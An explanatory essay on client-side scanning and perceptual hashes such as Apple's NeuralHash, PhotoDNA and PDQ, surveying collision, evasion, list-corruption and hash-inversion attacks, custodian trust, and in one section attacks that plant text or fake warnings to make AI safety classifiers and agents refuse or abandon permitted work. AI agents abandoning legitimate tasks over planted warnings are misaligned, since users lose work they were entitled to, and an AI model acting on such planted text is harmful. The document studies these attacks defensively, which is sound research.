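On 18 August 2021, thirteen days after Apple announced its plan, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, Ygvar had found the code hidden in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system already in use. Within hours, Cory Cornelius produced two obviously different images with the same hash.

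Apple replied the same day in Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. The company said that Ygvar had found a generic version of NeuralHash rather than the final one, and that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret, since it wanted researchers to check it. The second hash, which would recheck matches on Apple's servers, would remain secret.

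The experts Motherboard interviewed disagreed about how much this mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought an attacker could do no more than annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images until Apple learned to filter them out. Ryan Duff, who had researched iPhone security for years, said an ordinary user's own photos would almost never match, but someone might be able to send that user a photo that did.

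Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) was harsher, saying that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". That is not quite fair, because Apple had described the second hash, its safeguard against doctored images, about a week earlier, though not when it first announced the plan.

### What each of Apple's layers would have stopped

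To frame somebody under Apple's plan, an attacker would have needed hashes from the encrypted list and at least 30 doctored pictures that matched them. The victim would have had to save them all to iCloud Photos. The pictures would then have had to match on the second hash too, and convince a reviewer that they showed child abuse while looking harmless enough for the victim to keep. A picture could hardly do both, which is the best reason to think that few people would have been framed this way. An attacker who secretly controlled the victim's account could have planted real abuse images without needing collisions.

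The security engineer Eric Rescorla assessed the layers one by one in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* and answered his title's question "Not much". He expected the secrecy of the list to help only partly, because anyone who possessed a listed image could compute its hash with the extracted code, despite the encryption. The people most likely to possess such images are criminals, so the secrecy mainly stops pranksters and researchers.

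The second hash seemed like a good idea to Rescorla, but he could not tell how robust it would be. It helps only if images that falsely match under NeuralHash rarely do so under the second hash, and having different outputs doesn't guarantee this. If the second hash were simply the SHA-1 hash of NeuralHash's output, the two outputs would look nothing alike, but every NeuralHash collision would also be a collision in the second hash. Rescorla suggested that Apple publish statistics on how much the two hashes overlapped, which it could do without revealing how the second one worked.

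He considered human review the last safeguard. It would probably prevent most false reports to the police, but would work less well if reviewers had a huge number of pictures to check. It is weakest when the doctored picture is ambiguous, because reviewers see only a low-resolution copy.

None of these layers helps against evasion, because an image that gets past NeuralHash never reaches the others. The only countermeasure Rescorla could think of was to keep NeuralHash secret. But offenders could already avoid the scanner by turning off iCloud Photos, so Apple's design could only catch people who weren't trying to evade it.

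Rescorla's verdict seems right for false accusations, but false matches can also harm privacy. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues point out in *Squint Hard Enough*, a 2023 security conference paper, that a false match on an ordinary server does little harm to the user's privacy, because the company already holds the picture. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the company can see the picture only because of the match. Even a reviewer who clears the user has already seen something the encryption was supposed to keep private.

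Prokos and colleagues also describe how collisions could be used for surveillance. Someone who circulates a doctored picture among dissidents and can see the scanner's matches could learn who passed it on. That would take an insider or an intruder at the company, but there are precedents, such as the two former Twitter employees whom American prosecutors charged in 2019 with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Apple's threshold would have made this much harder than in a system that reports single matches, because one picture would not have revealed anything.

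### How often the attacks succeed

The pair of images from August 2021 proved only that a collision was possible. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, measured how often such attacks work. They extracted the NeuralHash model from a Mac, which gave them full access to it. They used hashes of dog photos in place of the secret list and tried to alter 10,000 unrelated images so that each matched one of those hashes. They succeeded with 90.8% of the images. Most of the changes were hard to notice, though some images had conspicuous patches of colour.

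Evasion was even easier. The researchers changed the hashes of all 10,000 images, usually with no visible difference. In a variant that altered as few pixels as possible, they succeeded with 98.2% of images, changing about 21 pixels in each on average. They counted a change of a single bit in the hash as success, which is a low bar in general but the right one for Apple's design, because it required an exact match.

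The study did not test the rest of Apple's system, including the second hash and human review. Its attackers could also aim for whichever dog hash was closest to each image, while a real attacker might know only a few hashes from the list. So the 90.8% is the success rate against the first of several layers, for an attacker who knows the whole list.

NeuralHash is a neural network, and researchers have known for years how to fool neural networks. PhotoDNA and PDQ, a hash function that Facebook published in 2019, work differently and take more effort to attack. Prokos and colleagues tested whether someone who could run these functions and had a target hash, but not the image behind it, could make another image match. In their main run on 30 random pairs of images, they succeeded with 17 pairs for PhotoDNA and all 30 for PDQ. A refined version of the attack raised the PhotoDNA success rate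 to 90%. An attempt on PhotoDNA took about four hours.

The researchers had to guess PhotoDNA's unpublished matching threshold from only 157 distinct images, and a stricter threshold would have made the attack harder. They withheld their attack code and told both companies about the results.

Three years later the same attack took seconds or minutes on a laptop. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) derived a mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. Knowing the full design, they produced exact and near matches and evaded detection, with success rates at or close to 100%. CyberInsider reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the current version.

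Deryck and colleagues show that it is easy to make PhotoDNA flag someone by sending them a doctored picture. They conclude that it is easy to incriminate someone this way, but that depends on whether the company closes accounts or files reports without looking at the picture. An employee who opens the file will see that it is harmless.

The most cited result on evasion comes from *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021), which tested five perceptual hash algorithms, including PDQ but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. In the main test, the attacker did not know how the algorithm worked but could run it as often as necessary and knew how close two hashes had to be to match. After the attacker altered them, more than 99.9% of the images escaped detection and still showed the same content.

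An operator might respond by adding the altered copies to the list. Jain and colleagues anticipated this and designed their attack to produce many different alterations of each image, so listing some of them would not catch the rest. The operator could also accept looser matches. Jain and colleagues estimated that matching loose enough to make the attack hard would probably flag more than a billion images a day, over a fifth of WhatsApp's daily photo uploads in 2017.

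### Why one study found the hashes robust

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that earlier researchers had given attackers unrealistic freedom. Their own attackers could not see inside the hash function, could run it about 5,000 times per image, and could change the image only slightly. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 images. No attempt to match a chosen hash succeeded, and at most 1% of attempts to evade PDQ did.

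The table compares these results with the figures Madden and colleagues give for earlier work. It gives the average change per pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white.

| Goal and function | Study | Runs of the function | Change to image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a chosen hash, PhotoDNA | Prokos and colleagues | 2 million | 0.19 | 83% |
| Match a chosen hash, PhotoDNA | Madden and colleagues | About 5,000 | Under 0.1 | 0% |
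| Match a chosen hash, PDQ | Prokos and colleagues | 600,000 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Match a chosen hash, PDQ | Madden and colleagues | About 5,000 | Under 0.1 | 0% |
| Evade PDQ | Jain and colleagues | Up to 8 million | 0.1 | 73% |
| Evade PDQ | Madden and colleagues | About 5,000 | Under 0.1 | At most 1% |
| Evade PhotoDNA | Prokos and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Evade PhotoDNA | Madden and colleagues | About 5,000 | Under 0.1 | Up to 92% |

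Much of the disagreement comes from the number of runs, which differs by a factor of more than 100 in most of these comparisons. Some of it comes from different definitions of a match. Madden and colleagues counted an attempt to match a chosen hash as successful only if fewer than 10% of the bits differed, while Prokos and colleagues allowed about 35% for PDQ. But when Prokos and colleagues let their PDQ attack run longer, it produced exact matches for every image, though with a lot of visible noise.

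The last row doesn't fit the paper's conclusion. PhotoDNA was the most widely used of the three functions, and the best attack evaded it 92% of the time even under the strict limits. The researchers propose flipping some of the hash's bits at random as a defence, which reduced this to 27%. That could work for PhotoDNA, which accepts near matches, but not for Apple's design, which needs exact ones. Their results for NeuralHash also understate how easily an image could evade Apple's scanner. They counted an evasion only if 30% of the bits changed, which the best attack achieved for 28% of images, but changing one bit would have been enough.

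How realistic the limits are depends on where the scanner runs. A company can limit how many images a customer submits to its server, and can close the account of someone who submits thousands of slight variations of one picture. Nobody can count how often people run a function on their own computers. Madden and colleagues say that slow software held them back, but a patient attacker could wait. They also justified hiding the design from the attacker because PhotoDNA was proprietary, but Deryck and colleagues have since worked out PhotoDNA's design. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that PDQ can withstand casual attacks on a server, but it provides little evidence about a scanner on a phone.

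### The dilemma of secrecy and openness

These results put the designer of a client-side scanner in a difficult position, which follows from four claims.

People can study a scanner that runs on their own devices. Ygvar needed only an ordinary copy of the operating system to do this. Nobody has published how the newer version of NeuralHash on Macs works, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could run it on any picture they liked.

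Someone who can study a current perceptual hash can also defeat it, though this is an observation about existing designs and hasn't been proven for every possible one. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider designing a hash that resists attackers with full knowledge of it a much harder open problem than designing one that only avoids natural collisions. A longer hash might help with natural collisions, but it also reveals more about the picture.

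Outsiders cannot verify a scanner that its maker hides from them. Apple asked people to trust its system partly because researchers could inspect the code and confirm that it compared photos only with the encrypted list. Rescorla noted that any serious effort to conceal NeuralHash would have undercut that reason for trust.

Secrecy doesn't last anyway. Microsoft and NCMEC have licensed PhotoDNA only under confidentiality agreements since its invention in 2009, and it normally runs on servers. Someone still extracted a working copy from forensic software in 2020, and it appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the following year. Extracting PhotoDNA took about eleven years, but NeuralHash was extracted less than two weeks after Apple announced the plan.

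If all four claims hold, the designer can choose a scanner that outsiders can both check and attack, or one that they can't check and will probably be able to attack later. Better research could overturn only the second claim. The designer could also avoid this choice by giving up perceptual hashing. If nearly all the abuse images that companies now detect are exact copies of listed files, a cryptographic hash would find almost as many, with practically no risk of forgery. Apple would then have needed neither the second hash nor visual inspection to guard against doctored images. Educated Guesswork raises this possibility but reports no known public data on how many detected images are exact copies. Companies that scan could easily publish the figure.

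Apple's answer was to divide the system, leaving NeuralHash open to inspection and keeping the second hash secret. Users had little to fear from being unable to inspect the second hash, because it could only reject matches that NeuralHash had already made. If it was badly designed, reviewers would see more false matches, but it could not have flagged anyone whom NeuralHash had cleared. A secret check that can only clear people requires much less trust than one that can accuse them. But it does nothing against evasion, so the dilemma remains there.

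### Planting text to trigger a safety classifier

Researchers have written a great deal about evading AI safety classifiers, or jailbreaking, but less about deliberately triggering false alarms. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) asked whether an attacker could use a classifier's mistakes to lock another person out of an AI service. In their main test, the attacker could examine the classifier and insert text into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with a template that an app adds to whatever the user types. About 30 characters of seemingly harmless text made Llama Guard 3, a classifier that anyone can download, block more than 97% of legitimate requests.

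The hard part is getting the text into somebody else's requests. The researchers did not test this step and only described plausible routes, such as software flaws and phishing. An attacker who can insert the text could cause plenty of other damage. Zhang and colleagues reply that this attack is harder to notice than shutting down the victim's app, since the victim sees only a safeguard that seems overcautious.

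Many AI assistants look up documents before they answer, and some of the collections they search accept contributions from the public, which gives attackers an easier way to block answers. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a single document for each question they wanted to block. Each document made a harmless subject seem too risky to discuss but contained no instruction to refuse. They tested the attack on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a filter in place that was meant to remove malicious documents. On average, it succeeded about 67% more often than the best earlier attacks.

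The researchers developed each document against a different model, without experimenting on the systems they attacked, and found that it worked on those systems too. They attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar things for similar reasons. The attack blocks only the questions that the attacker has prepared for, and only if the assistant finds the document.

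A false alarm can make an AI agent abandon a task. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) put fabricated compliance warnings into documents that agents read while doing legitimate office work. Xiao then counted how often agents failed with the warning present on tasks they could complete without it. The attacker could write to these documents but not to the official records, which still showed that the work was permitted. The test covered 51 tasks and three models.

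| Model | Failures with ordinary instructions | Failures when told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The instruction to be careful made every model easier to manipulate, and the model that had resisted best became the easiest to manipulate. Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the tasks without a false warning under either instruction, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the problem.

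Xiao then told the agents which sources were authoritative and asked them to check warnings against those sources before stopping. On 15 document tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate despite the false warning rose from 13% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. The samples are small, with mostly one run per task, and the experimenter supplied the labels saying which sources to trust. A real system would have to determine which sources to trust and protect the labels from forgery. On a set of publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%.

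Sensitivity to particular words probably explains part of this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer networks, so every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. An attacker could therefore set off safeguards on purpose by using such words.

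In a hash collision, a doctored photo matches an abuse image but looks nothing like one, so a person can see the mistake immediately. The planted text in these attacks often does resemble something dangerous, and the classifier or agent may be reacting as its developer intended. The studies also measured a different kind of harm, namely refusals and abandoned tasks. None tested whether planted text could get somebody's account closed or reported to the police.

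### Which protections carry over

Most AI developers run their classifiers on their own servers, so they avoid the worst of Apple's dilemma. Attackers can't inspect such a classifier directly, and the developer can limit their attempts and close suspicious accounts, so the restrictions that Madden and colleagues assumed are realistic here. But Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can practise on a different model and not query the target until the attack is ready. Secrecy also doesn't protect a classifier that people can download, such as Llama Guard.

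Developers can also install a retrained server-side classifier the same day, although outside tests of the previous version may then no longer apply. Apple had promised to change NeuralHash and the list only through operating system updates, so that everyone would get the same version and researchers could inspect it. Any change to NeuralHash would also have required custodians to recompute the whole list. Rescorla thought an occasional change would be useful because it would catch images that people had altered to evade the previous version, but he did not think Apple could do it often.

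Layered checks work for AI monitors only if the checks have different weaknesses, and AI monitors may be worse off than Apple in this respect. In the earlier example of a service with a billion messages, a second model reduced 500,000 false alarms to 5,000. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 harmless messages that the first model wrongly flags. If the second model's errors were independent, about 100 of them would reach the reviewers. If the two models have learned similar criteria and the second also flags 60% of the messages, 6,000 get through, more than doubling the number of false alarms the reviewers receive. At two minutes each, reviewing the extra messages would take 200 hours. A different kind of check, such as comparing a warning with official records, seems more likely than a second language model to fail independently of the first.

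Human review protects people from false accusations, but not from refusals, which happen in seconds, before any employee looks at them. Making the consequences of a false alarm milder may help more. In its threat review, Apple considered what would happen if somebody sent a child a picture doctored to trigger the nudity warning in Messages. A child who opened it would find a harmless picture, and any parents who got a notification could look at it themselves, so the attacker would gain little.

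Review is still essential where an alarm can lead to a closed account or a police report, but a planted request for a weapon recipe looks the same to a reviewer as a real one. To clear the user, the reviewer has to know which words the user typed and which came from a template, a web page or somebody else's document, so the monitor has to record the source of each piece of text.

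## Trust in the custodians of lists and dangerous material

A scanner that never confuses two images will still flag innocent people if its hash list contains the wrong images. Apple could not have ruled this out for its own scanner. In its security review, Apple explained that NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess CSAM. Apple would therefore have had to accept hashes of images it could not look at. In the same review, it assumed that some entries might be harmless pictures that a child-safety organisation had included in error or under coercion.

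A custodian can also fail because an insider or supplier corrupts the list, or because the list leaks. Apple's main remedy was to use only entries that custodians in two countries had submitted independently. That helps against some of these failures, does nothing about others, and makes one worse.

### Who may hold the images

NCMEC is a private non-profit organisation, but Congress has defined much of its work. Testifying for NCMEC before a Senate committee, Shehan (2026) said that Congress had designated it to help the police find children exploited by traffickers and to identify the victims shown in CSAM. Identifying victims is one reason to keep the images, since an analyst may recognise a room or a piece of clothing from an older picture.

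The chapter of the US Code (2022) on child exploitation requires technology companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline and lets NCMEC give them hashes. It also generally protects NCMEC from being sued for careless mistakes in this work, but not for malice, recklessness or intentional misconduct. In exchange, section 2258D requires NCMEC to minimise the number of employees who can see the images.

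This arrangement has made it hard to say whether NCMEC is private. In *Ackerman*, a federal appeals court noted that NCMEC ran the CyberTipline with government funding, under statutory duties, and with "special dispensation" to possess contraband. John T. Floyd's *National Center for Missing & Exploited Children Is a Government Agent*, a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that the court treated NCMEC as part of the government or its agent, so constitutional limits on searches apply to it. Courts still disagree about how far those limits reach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet*, another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had flagged and reported through NCMEC.

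Internet companies provide most of the funding for the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. British law gives a defence to people who must copy abuse images to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a memorandum between prosecutors and police chiefs recognises the IWF's role. Its position therefore depends more on an understanding with the authorities than NCMEC's does.

Neither country's exception amounts to a system of inspection. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024), which opposes client-side scanning, found no recognised national or international regime for governing or accrediting CSAM databases. Each operator develops its own cybersecurity measures. Police officers privately told the organisation that they had trouble keeping the growing number of databases consistent.

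### An album cover on the blacklist

On 4 December 2008, somebody reported a Wikipedia article to the IWF. The article, about the German band Scorpions' 1976 album *Virgin Killer*, showed the original cover, a photograph of a naked prepubescent girl. The IWF added the page to the blacklist that British internet providers used. By the next day, Wikipedia's administrators had noticed that six providers were filtering the site, according to EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* (2008).

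According to IT Pro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008), Wikipedia said the block kept more than 95% of British internet users from reading the article and also interfered with editing. On 9 December, the IWF took the page off its list because the image had been widely available for so long, though it still considered the image potentially illegal. It admitted that its attempt to make such images less available "had the opposite effect".

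The IWF's analysts had identified the picture correctly. If they made a mistake, it was applying the law without enough regard for context. Better hashing would not have prevented that, and a second analyst with the same instructions might well have agreed with them.

It helped that the block was visible. Wikipedia's administrators noticed it within a day, knew which page had caused it, and could argue about the picture in public. If Apple's list had included a hash of the same cover, nobody would have seen any effect on their phone. A single match would not have reached Apple's threshold of 30, but a company that acts on single matches could have closed the accounts of people who had only saved the cover of a record they owned.

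*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of companies' transparency reports, describes a similar case in which pranksters promised people rewards for posting a falsely labelled image. Those who posted it received no reward, and the platform automatically closed their accounts without explanation. The false label may not have come from a custodian, since platforms also keep their own lists. Either way, once people discover a bad entry, they can use it against others without knowing anything about hashing.

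Custodians also make mistakes about their own tools. In a 2023 report to Congress, NCMEC said that images with the same MD5 hash are identical. MD5 is an old cryptographic hash function, and researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. The practical danger is small, because nobody can yet make a file that matches the hash of a file somebody else made. But it is worrying that an organisation whose lists can cause people to lose their accounts overstated the reliability of its methods to the legislators who oversee it.

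### Coercion and covert control

No government is publicly known to have forced NCMEC or the IWF to list a harmless image. The argument that one might is based on incentives and on what governments have done elsewhere. Abelson and colleagues argue that if client-side scanning became widespread, states would have an enormous incentive to subvert the organisations that compile the lists, especially if the lists were secret. A state could also recruit individual employees or hack their computers.

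The most instructive precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to governments around the world. American and German intelligence services secretly owned it for decades, which gave them access to much of its customers' diplomatic and military traffic. The customers had chosen a supplier in a neutral country and had no reason to think two foreign governments controlled it.

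Apple argued that coercing a custodian would achieve little, because Apple employees would review flagged photos before reporting anyone. If a government had added a photograph of a protest to the list, the reviewers would have seen that the flagged photos showed a protest and sent the case to Apple's engineers. To get anyone reported, the government would also have had to tell the reviewers which harmless pictures to report and coerce them into doing so.

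This is a good argument about false reports to the police under Apple's design, but it does not apply to a system that sends matches straight to an agency, where nobody independent would notice the protest. It also depends on Apple's reviewers being harder to coerce than the custodian. But they work for one company, and governments can regulate that company and ban its products.

### Using a corrupted list to watch a place

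An honest, careful custodian can still end up with a corrupted list, because it depends on others for material. Police forces, for example, submit images they have seized. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) tests what a dishonest supplier could do with this access.

In their scenario, the attacker is a government agency or an insider at the scanning company who can submit images to the custodian and see the photos the scanner flags. The submitted images look like ordinary illegal material, so the custodian accepts them, but their hashes match photos of a place the attacker wants to watch. When people take pictures there, their phones flag the pictures, so the attacker can watch the place almost as if through a hidden camera.

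The researchers used photos of animals in place of illegal images and built a list of 100,000 hashes. They then measured how many visitors' photos the scanner would flag if the attacker had planted 5,000 entries, or 5% of the list.

| Place | Photos flagged with PDQ | Photos flagged with NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 18% | 40% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 38% | 28% |
| Stonehenge | 41% | 37% |
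| Pyramids of Giza | 31% | 23% |
| Indoor room 1 | 29% | 57% |
| Indoor room 2 | 59% | 85% |

The average is just over 40%. NeuralHash did especially well in the two rooms, where the researchers could take thousands of pictures in advance. For the tourist sites, they relied on a few hundred photos from Instagram.

The number of planted entries matters more than their share of the list, because a photo needs to match only one entry. The 5,000 entries that make up 5% of this list would be 0.5% of a list of a million. With only 1,000 planted entries, the scanner still flagged between 8% and 74% of the photos, depending on the place and the hash function. However, the attacker needs a different illegal image for each entry and has to get every one past the custodian. That would be difficult for most people but perhaps not for a police force that has seized a large collection.

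The attack would probably have failed against Apple's design. Hooda and colleagues counted two NeuralHash outputs as a match if up to 10% of their bits differed, but Apple required all 96 bits to agree. Their looser setting flagged about 1% of harmless photos, which is 10,000 times the error rate Apple assumed. A customer with 3,000 ordinary photos could expect 30 false matches, and no company could run a service with that error rate. The attack also works poorly for pictures of people. When a person filled a quarter of the frame, the share of photos that NeuralHash flagged fell from 65% to 22%, and when the person filled more than about a third, it fell to zero.

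Hooda and colleagues found that matching strict enough to prevent this surveillance would reduce NeuralHash's detection of moderately altered illegal images from about 40% to 2%. Loosening the matching to catch offenders who crop or recolour their pictures therefore also makes a corrupted list more useful for spying.

Child Safety in Europe's *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025), which supports scanning, replies to this kind of objection that legislation, oversight, automated checks and third-party verification prevent people from tampering with the databases, and that attackers have easier options than misusing detection tools. It is right about the easier options, since an agency that wants to watch a room can usually hide a camera in it. But most of the safeguards would still need to be built, given that the Internet Society found no accreditation regime a year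 earlier.

Most of the debate concerns what an attacker might add to a hash database. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on tracing the origin of digital media, notes that an attacker could also delete entries. A corrupt employee might do this to protect an offender. A deletion would be harder to discover than an addition, because a missing entry produces no false alarms to investigate.

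### What a leaked list reveals

A leaked list would make collision attacks much easier, because an attacker needs the hash of a listed image. The Internet Society says that losing a whole database would be catastrophic for the police, and that even a small number of hashes would let criminals flood the system with false matches. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* compares attacks on individuals after such a leak to swatting, in which a hoaxer sends armed police to somebody's home, but here the target would be the victim's online accounts. Offenders could also check their own collections against the list to learn which images the police did not know about.

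The children in the images could suffer too if the hashes reveal what the images show. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues trained an image-generating model to reconstruct celebrity portraits from their hashes alone. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and a simpler function called aHash. The reconstructions often showed the right hair colour and length, the shape of the face, and some of the background. They needed only 1,000 training images and about 86 hours on a 2015 graphics processor.

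The reconstructed pictures are more persuasive than the measurements of their accuracy. The researchers scored each reconstruction by hashing it and counting how many bits matched the hash of the original portrait. Reconstructions from PhotoDNA hashes scored 87% on average with aHash but 61% with PDQ. Those from NeuralHash scored 53% with PDQ. The hashes of two unrelated pictures agree on about half their bits by chance, although Hawkes and colleagues suggest that even a score of 50% means half of the image's features are correct. A model trained only on portraits will also produce a plausible face from any hash.

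The evidence of leakage is therefore strong for PhotoDNA, whose hashes are by far the longest, and weak for NeuralHash. Deryck and colleagues also recovered the rough shapes of an image from its PhotoDNA hash. Nobody has published such a test on abuse images. It would be prudent to protect PhotoDNA hashes almost as carefully as the pictures themselves, as Hawkes and colleagues recommend.

Their results matter most for Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people who fear that somebody will spread sexual images taken of them before they turned 18. The image stays on the user's device, which computes a PDQ hash and sends it to NCMEC. NCMEC then shares the hash with participating platforms so they can look for the image. The service received 89,000 hashes in 2023, and NCMEC assured users on its website that nobody could recreate an image from a hash. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between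 August and December of that year to say this was wrong. They received no reply, and the website didn't change.

They advise people to submit a hash only if they know the image is online or have serious reason to expect it will be soon. That advice is doubtful for a teenager who is being blackmailed, because a blurry reconstruction in the wrong hands seems less dangerous than the original on Instagram. Their technical proposal, private set intersection, is better. Apple had planned to use it, and it could let platforms find matching images without NCMEC or the platforms learning the other hashes.

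A leak is also hard to repair. A custodian that holds the original images can compute new hashes with a different function and retire the old ones. Take It Down has only the hashes, so every user would have to submit their images again.

### Apple's rule of two jurisdictions

Under Apple's rule, an entry that appeared on only one custodian's list would never reach customers' phones. If the custodians work independently, this is a powerful check on mistakes. Suppose two custodians review the same harmless images, and each wrongly lists one in 10,000. Both will list the same harmless image only once in 100 million. If the second custodian instead copies a tenth of the first one's entries without looking at them and reviews the rest independently, the rate rises to about one in 100,000, which is a thousand times worse.

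Such copying is a realistic concern, because child-safety organisations have good reasons to share. An image that one finds may be circulating everywhere, and reviewing it again costs money and distresses staff. NCMEC and the IWF agreed in 2019 to exchange hashes. Apple did not name its second custodian, as Educated Guesswork pointed out at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether that custodian's sources overlapped with NCMEC's.

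Shared suppliers cause a subtler problem. If a police force sends the same file to two custodians, both can examine it carefully, agree that it is illegal, and compute the same hash. A doctored file like those Hooda and colleagues describe would then pass Apple's test without either custodian doing anything wrong.

Educated Guesswork suggests that two governments could also agree to add each other's images to their lists, perhaps through an arrangement like Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An American and a British custodian would satisfy Apple's rule, even though few governments cooperate more closely than theirs. Crypto AG shows that two governments can keep a joint operation secret for decades. A more diverse pair of countries would make collusion less likely, but few companies would want a custodian in a country whose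 government they trusted less.

| Failure | Effect of the rule | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian lists a harmless image by mistake | Keeps the entry off phones | The other copies the entry or makes the same mistake |
| A government coerces one custodian | Keeps the entry off phones | Two governments cooperate |
| An insider adds an entry at one custodian | Keeps the entry off phones | The other custodian copies the entry |
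| A supplier submits doctored images | Helps if the supplier reaches only one custodian | Both receive the same file |
| An insider deletes an entry | Makes the damage worse | Always |
| A list leaks | None | Always |

The rule makes deletion a greater risk because either custodian can now remove an entry from every phone. It also leaves out images that only one custodian knows about. These might include pictures of recent victims that have not yet spread abroad, and such pictures are among the most valuable to find.

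An audit could confirm that Apple had combined the lists correctly. But as Educated Guesswork notes, this would show only that two organisations had submitted each entry, and somebody would still have to look at the image to know whether it belonged on the list.

### Research without the real images

The laws that keep abuse images away from companies also keep them away from independent researchers. After Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found unexpectedly many collisions among photos of faces, they contacted organisations with access to real CSAM to see whether the same thing happened there. None had responded positively by the time the researchers submitted their paper, though they planned to keep trying.

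Other researchers have also had to use stand-ins, such as photos of animals or celebrities. These images can show how a hash function can fail, but not how often it fails on the material it was built for. Apple could test NeuralHash against a list made from NCMEC's collection, so a company that wants to launch a scanner can get evidence that its critics can't.

Custodians may have sound reasons to refuse. They have limited staff and a duty to the victims, and a paper about what their lists miss could help offenders. But a collision test doesn't require researchers to see any images. They could send their software to the custodian, whose employees would run it and return only the number of matches. Abelson and colleagues go further and argue that outsiders able to mount an adversarial challenge need access to the target images. They say countries where the images are illegal should create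 a legal safe haven for auditors, as many already do for the people who compile the lists.

### Custody of dangerous knowledge in AI

AI developers face the same difficulty when they need material that is secret, illegal or too dangerous to share. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that detects attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. American law tightly restricts who may see weapon designs, so Anthropic could not collect them as training data, just as Apple could not collect abuse images. Instead, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power. Anthropic then tested the classifier on artificial conversations. It reported 96% accuracy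 in preliminary tests and said the classifier was already monitoring Claude's traffic.

The NNSA holds the weapons secrets, while Anthropic holds the indicators and the classifier. Anthropic can't check whether the agency left out something important, and outsiders can't check either organization. But Anthropic's staff are better placed than Apple's would have been to notice an improper addition, because the indicators are written in words rather than as hashes, which are meaningless strings of digits. If the list included criticism of nuclear policy, an employee could read it and object.

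If the indicators leaked, a weapon builder could learn which questions specialists find suspicious, and so which to avoid or disguise. That would be serious, but much less harmful than a leak of the designs, which Anthropic never received. NCMEC gives companies hashes rather than images for the same reason, and the nuclear indicators probably reveal less than a PhotoDNA hash does.

A tester who asks an image generator for CSAM and gets it may have committed a crime, even if nobody started with any illegal images. In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations such as the IWF to test whether models can produce such material. This is close to the safe haven that Abelson and colleagues wanted, although it covers AI models rather than hash lists.

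Here the testers become custodians, because they hold any images the model produces and the requests that produced them. The government can check the testers through the conditions it attaches to their authorisation, but the public learns only what the testers choose to publish. If the images leaked, they could harm any real children whose likenesses appeared in them. Leaked requests might be more dangerous in the long run, because a developer can block them on its own servers but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

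Companies that make DNA to order also screen orders against a list of hazards, in their case genetic sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins. Many of these sequences are already public, but the list is sensitive because it could reveal which obscure sequences specialists consider especially dangerous. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts both the list and the orders, so the DNA company doesn't learn what is on the list and SecureDNA doesn't learn what the customer ordered. Ronald Rivest, who co-wrote *Bugs in our pockets*, also worked on the cryptography behind this approach.

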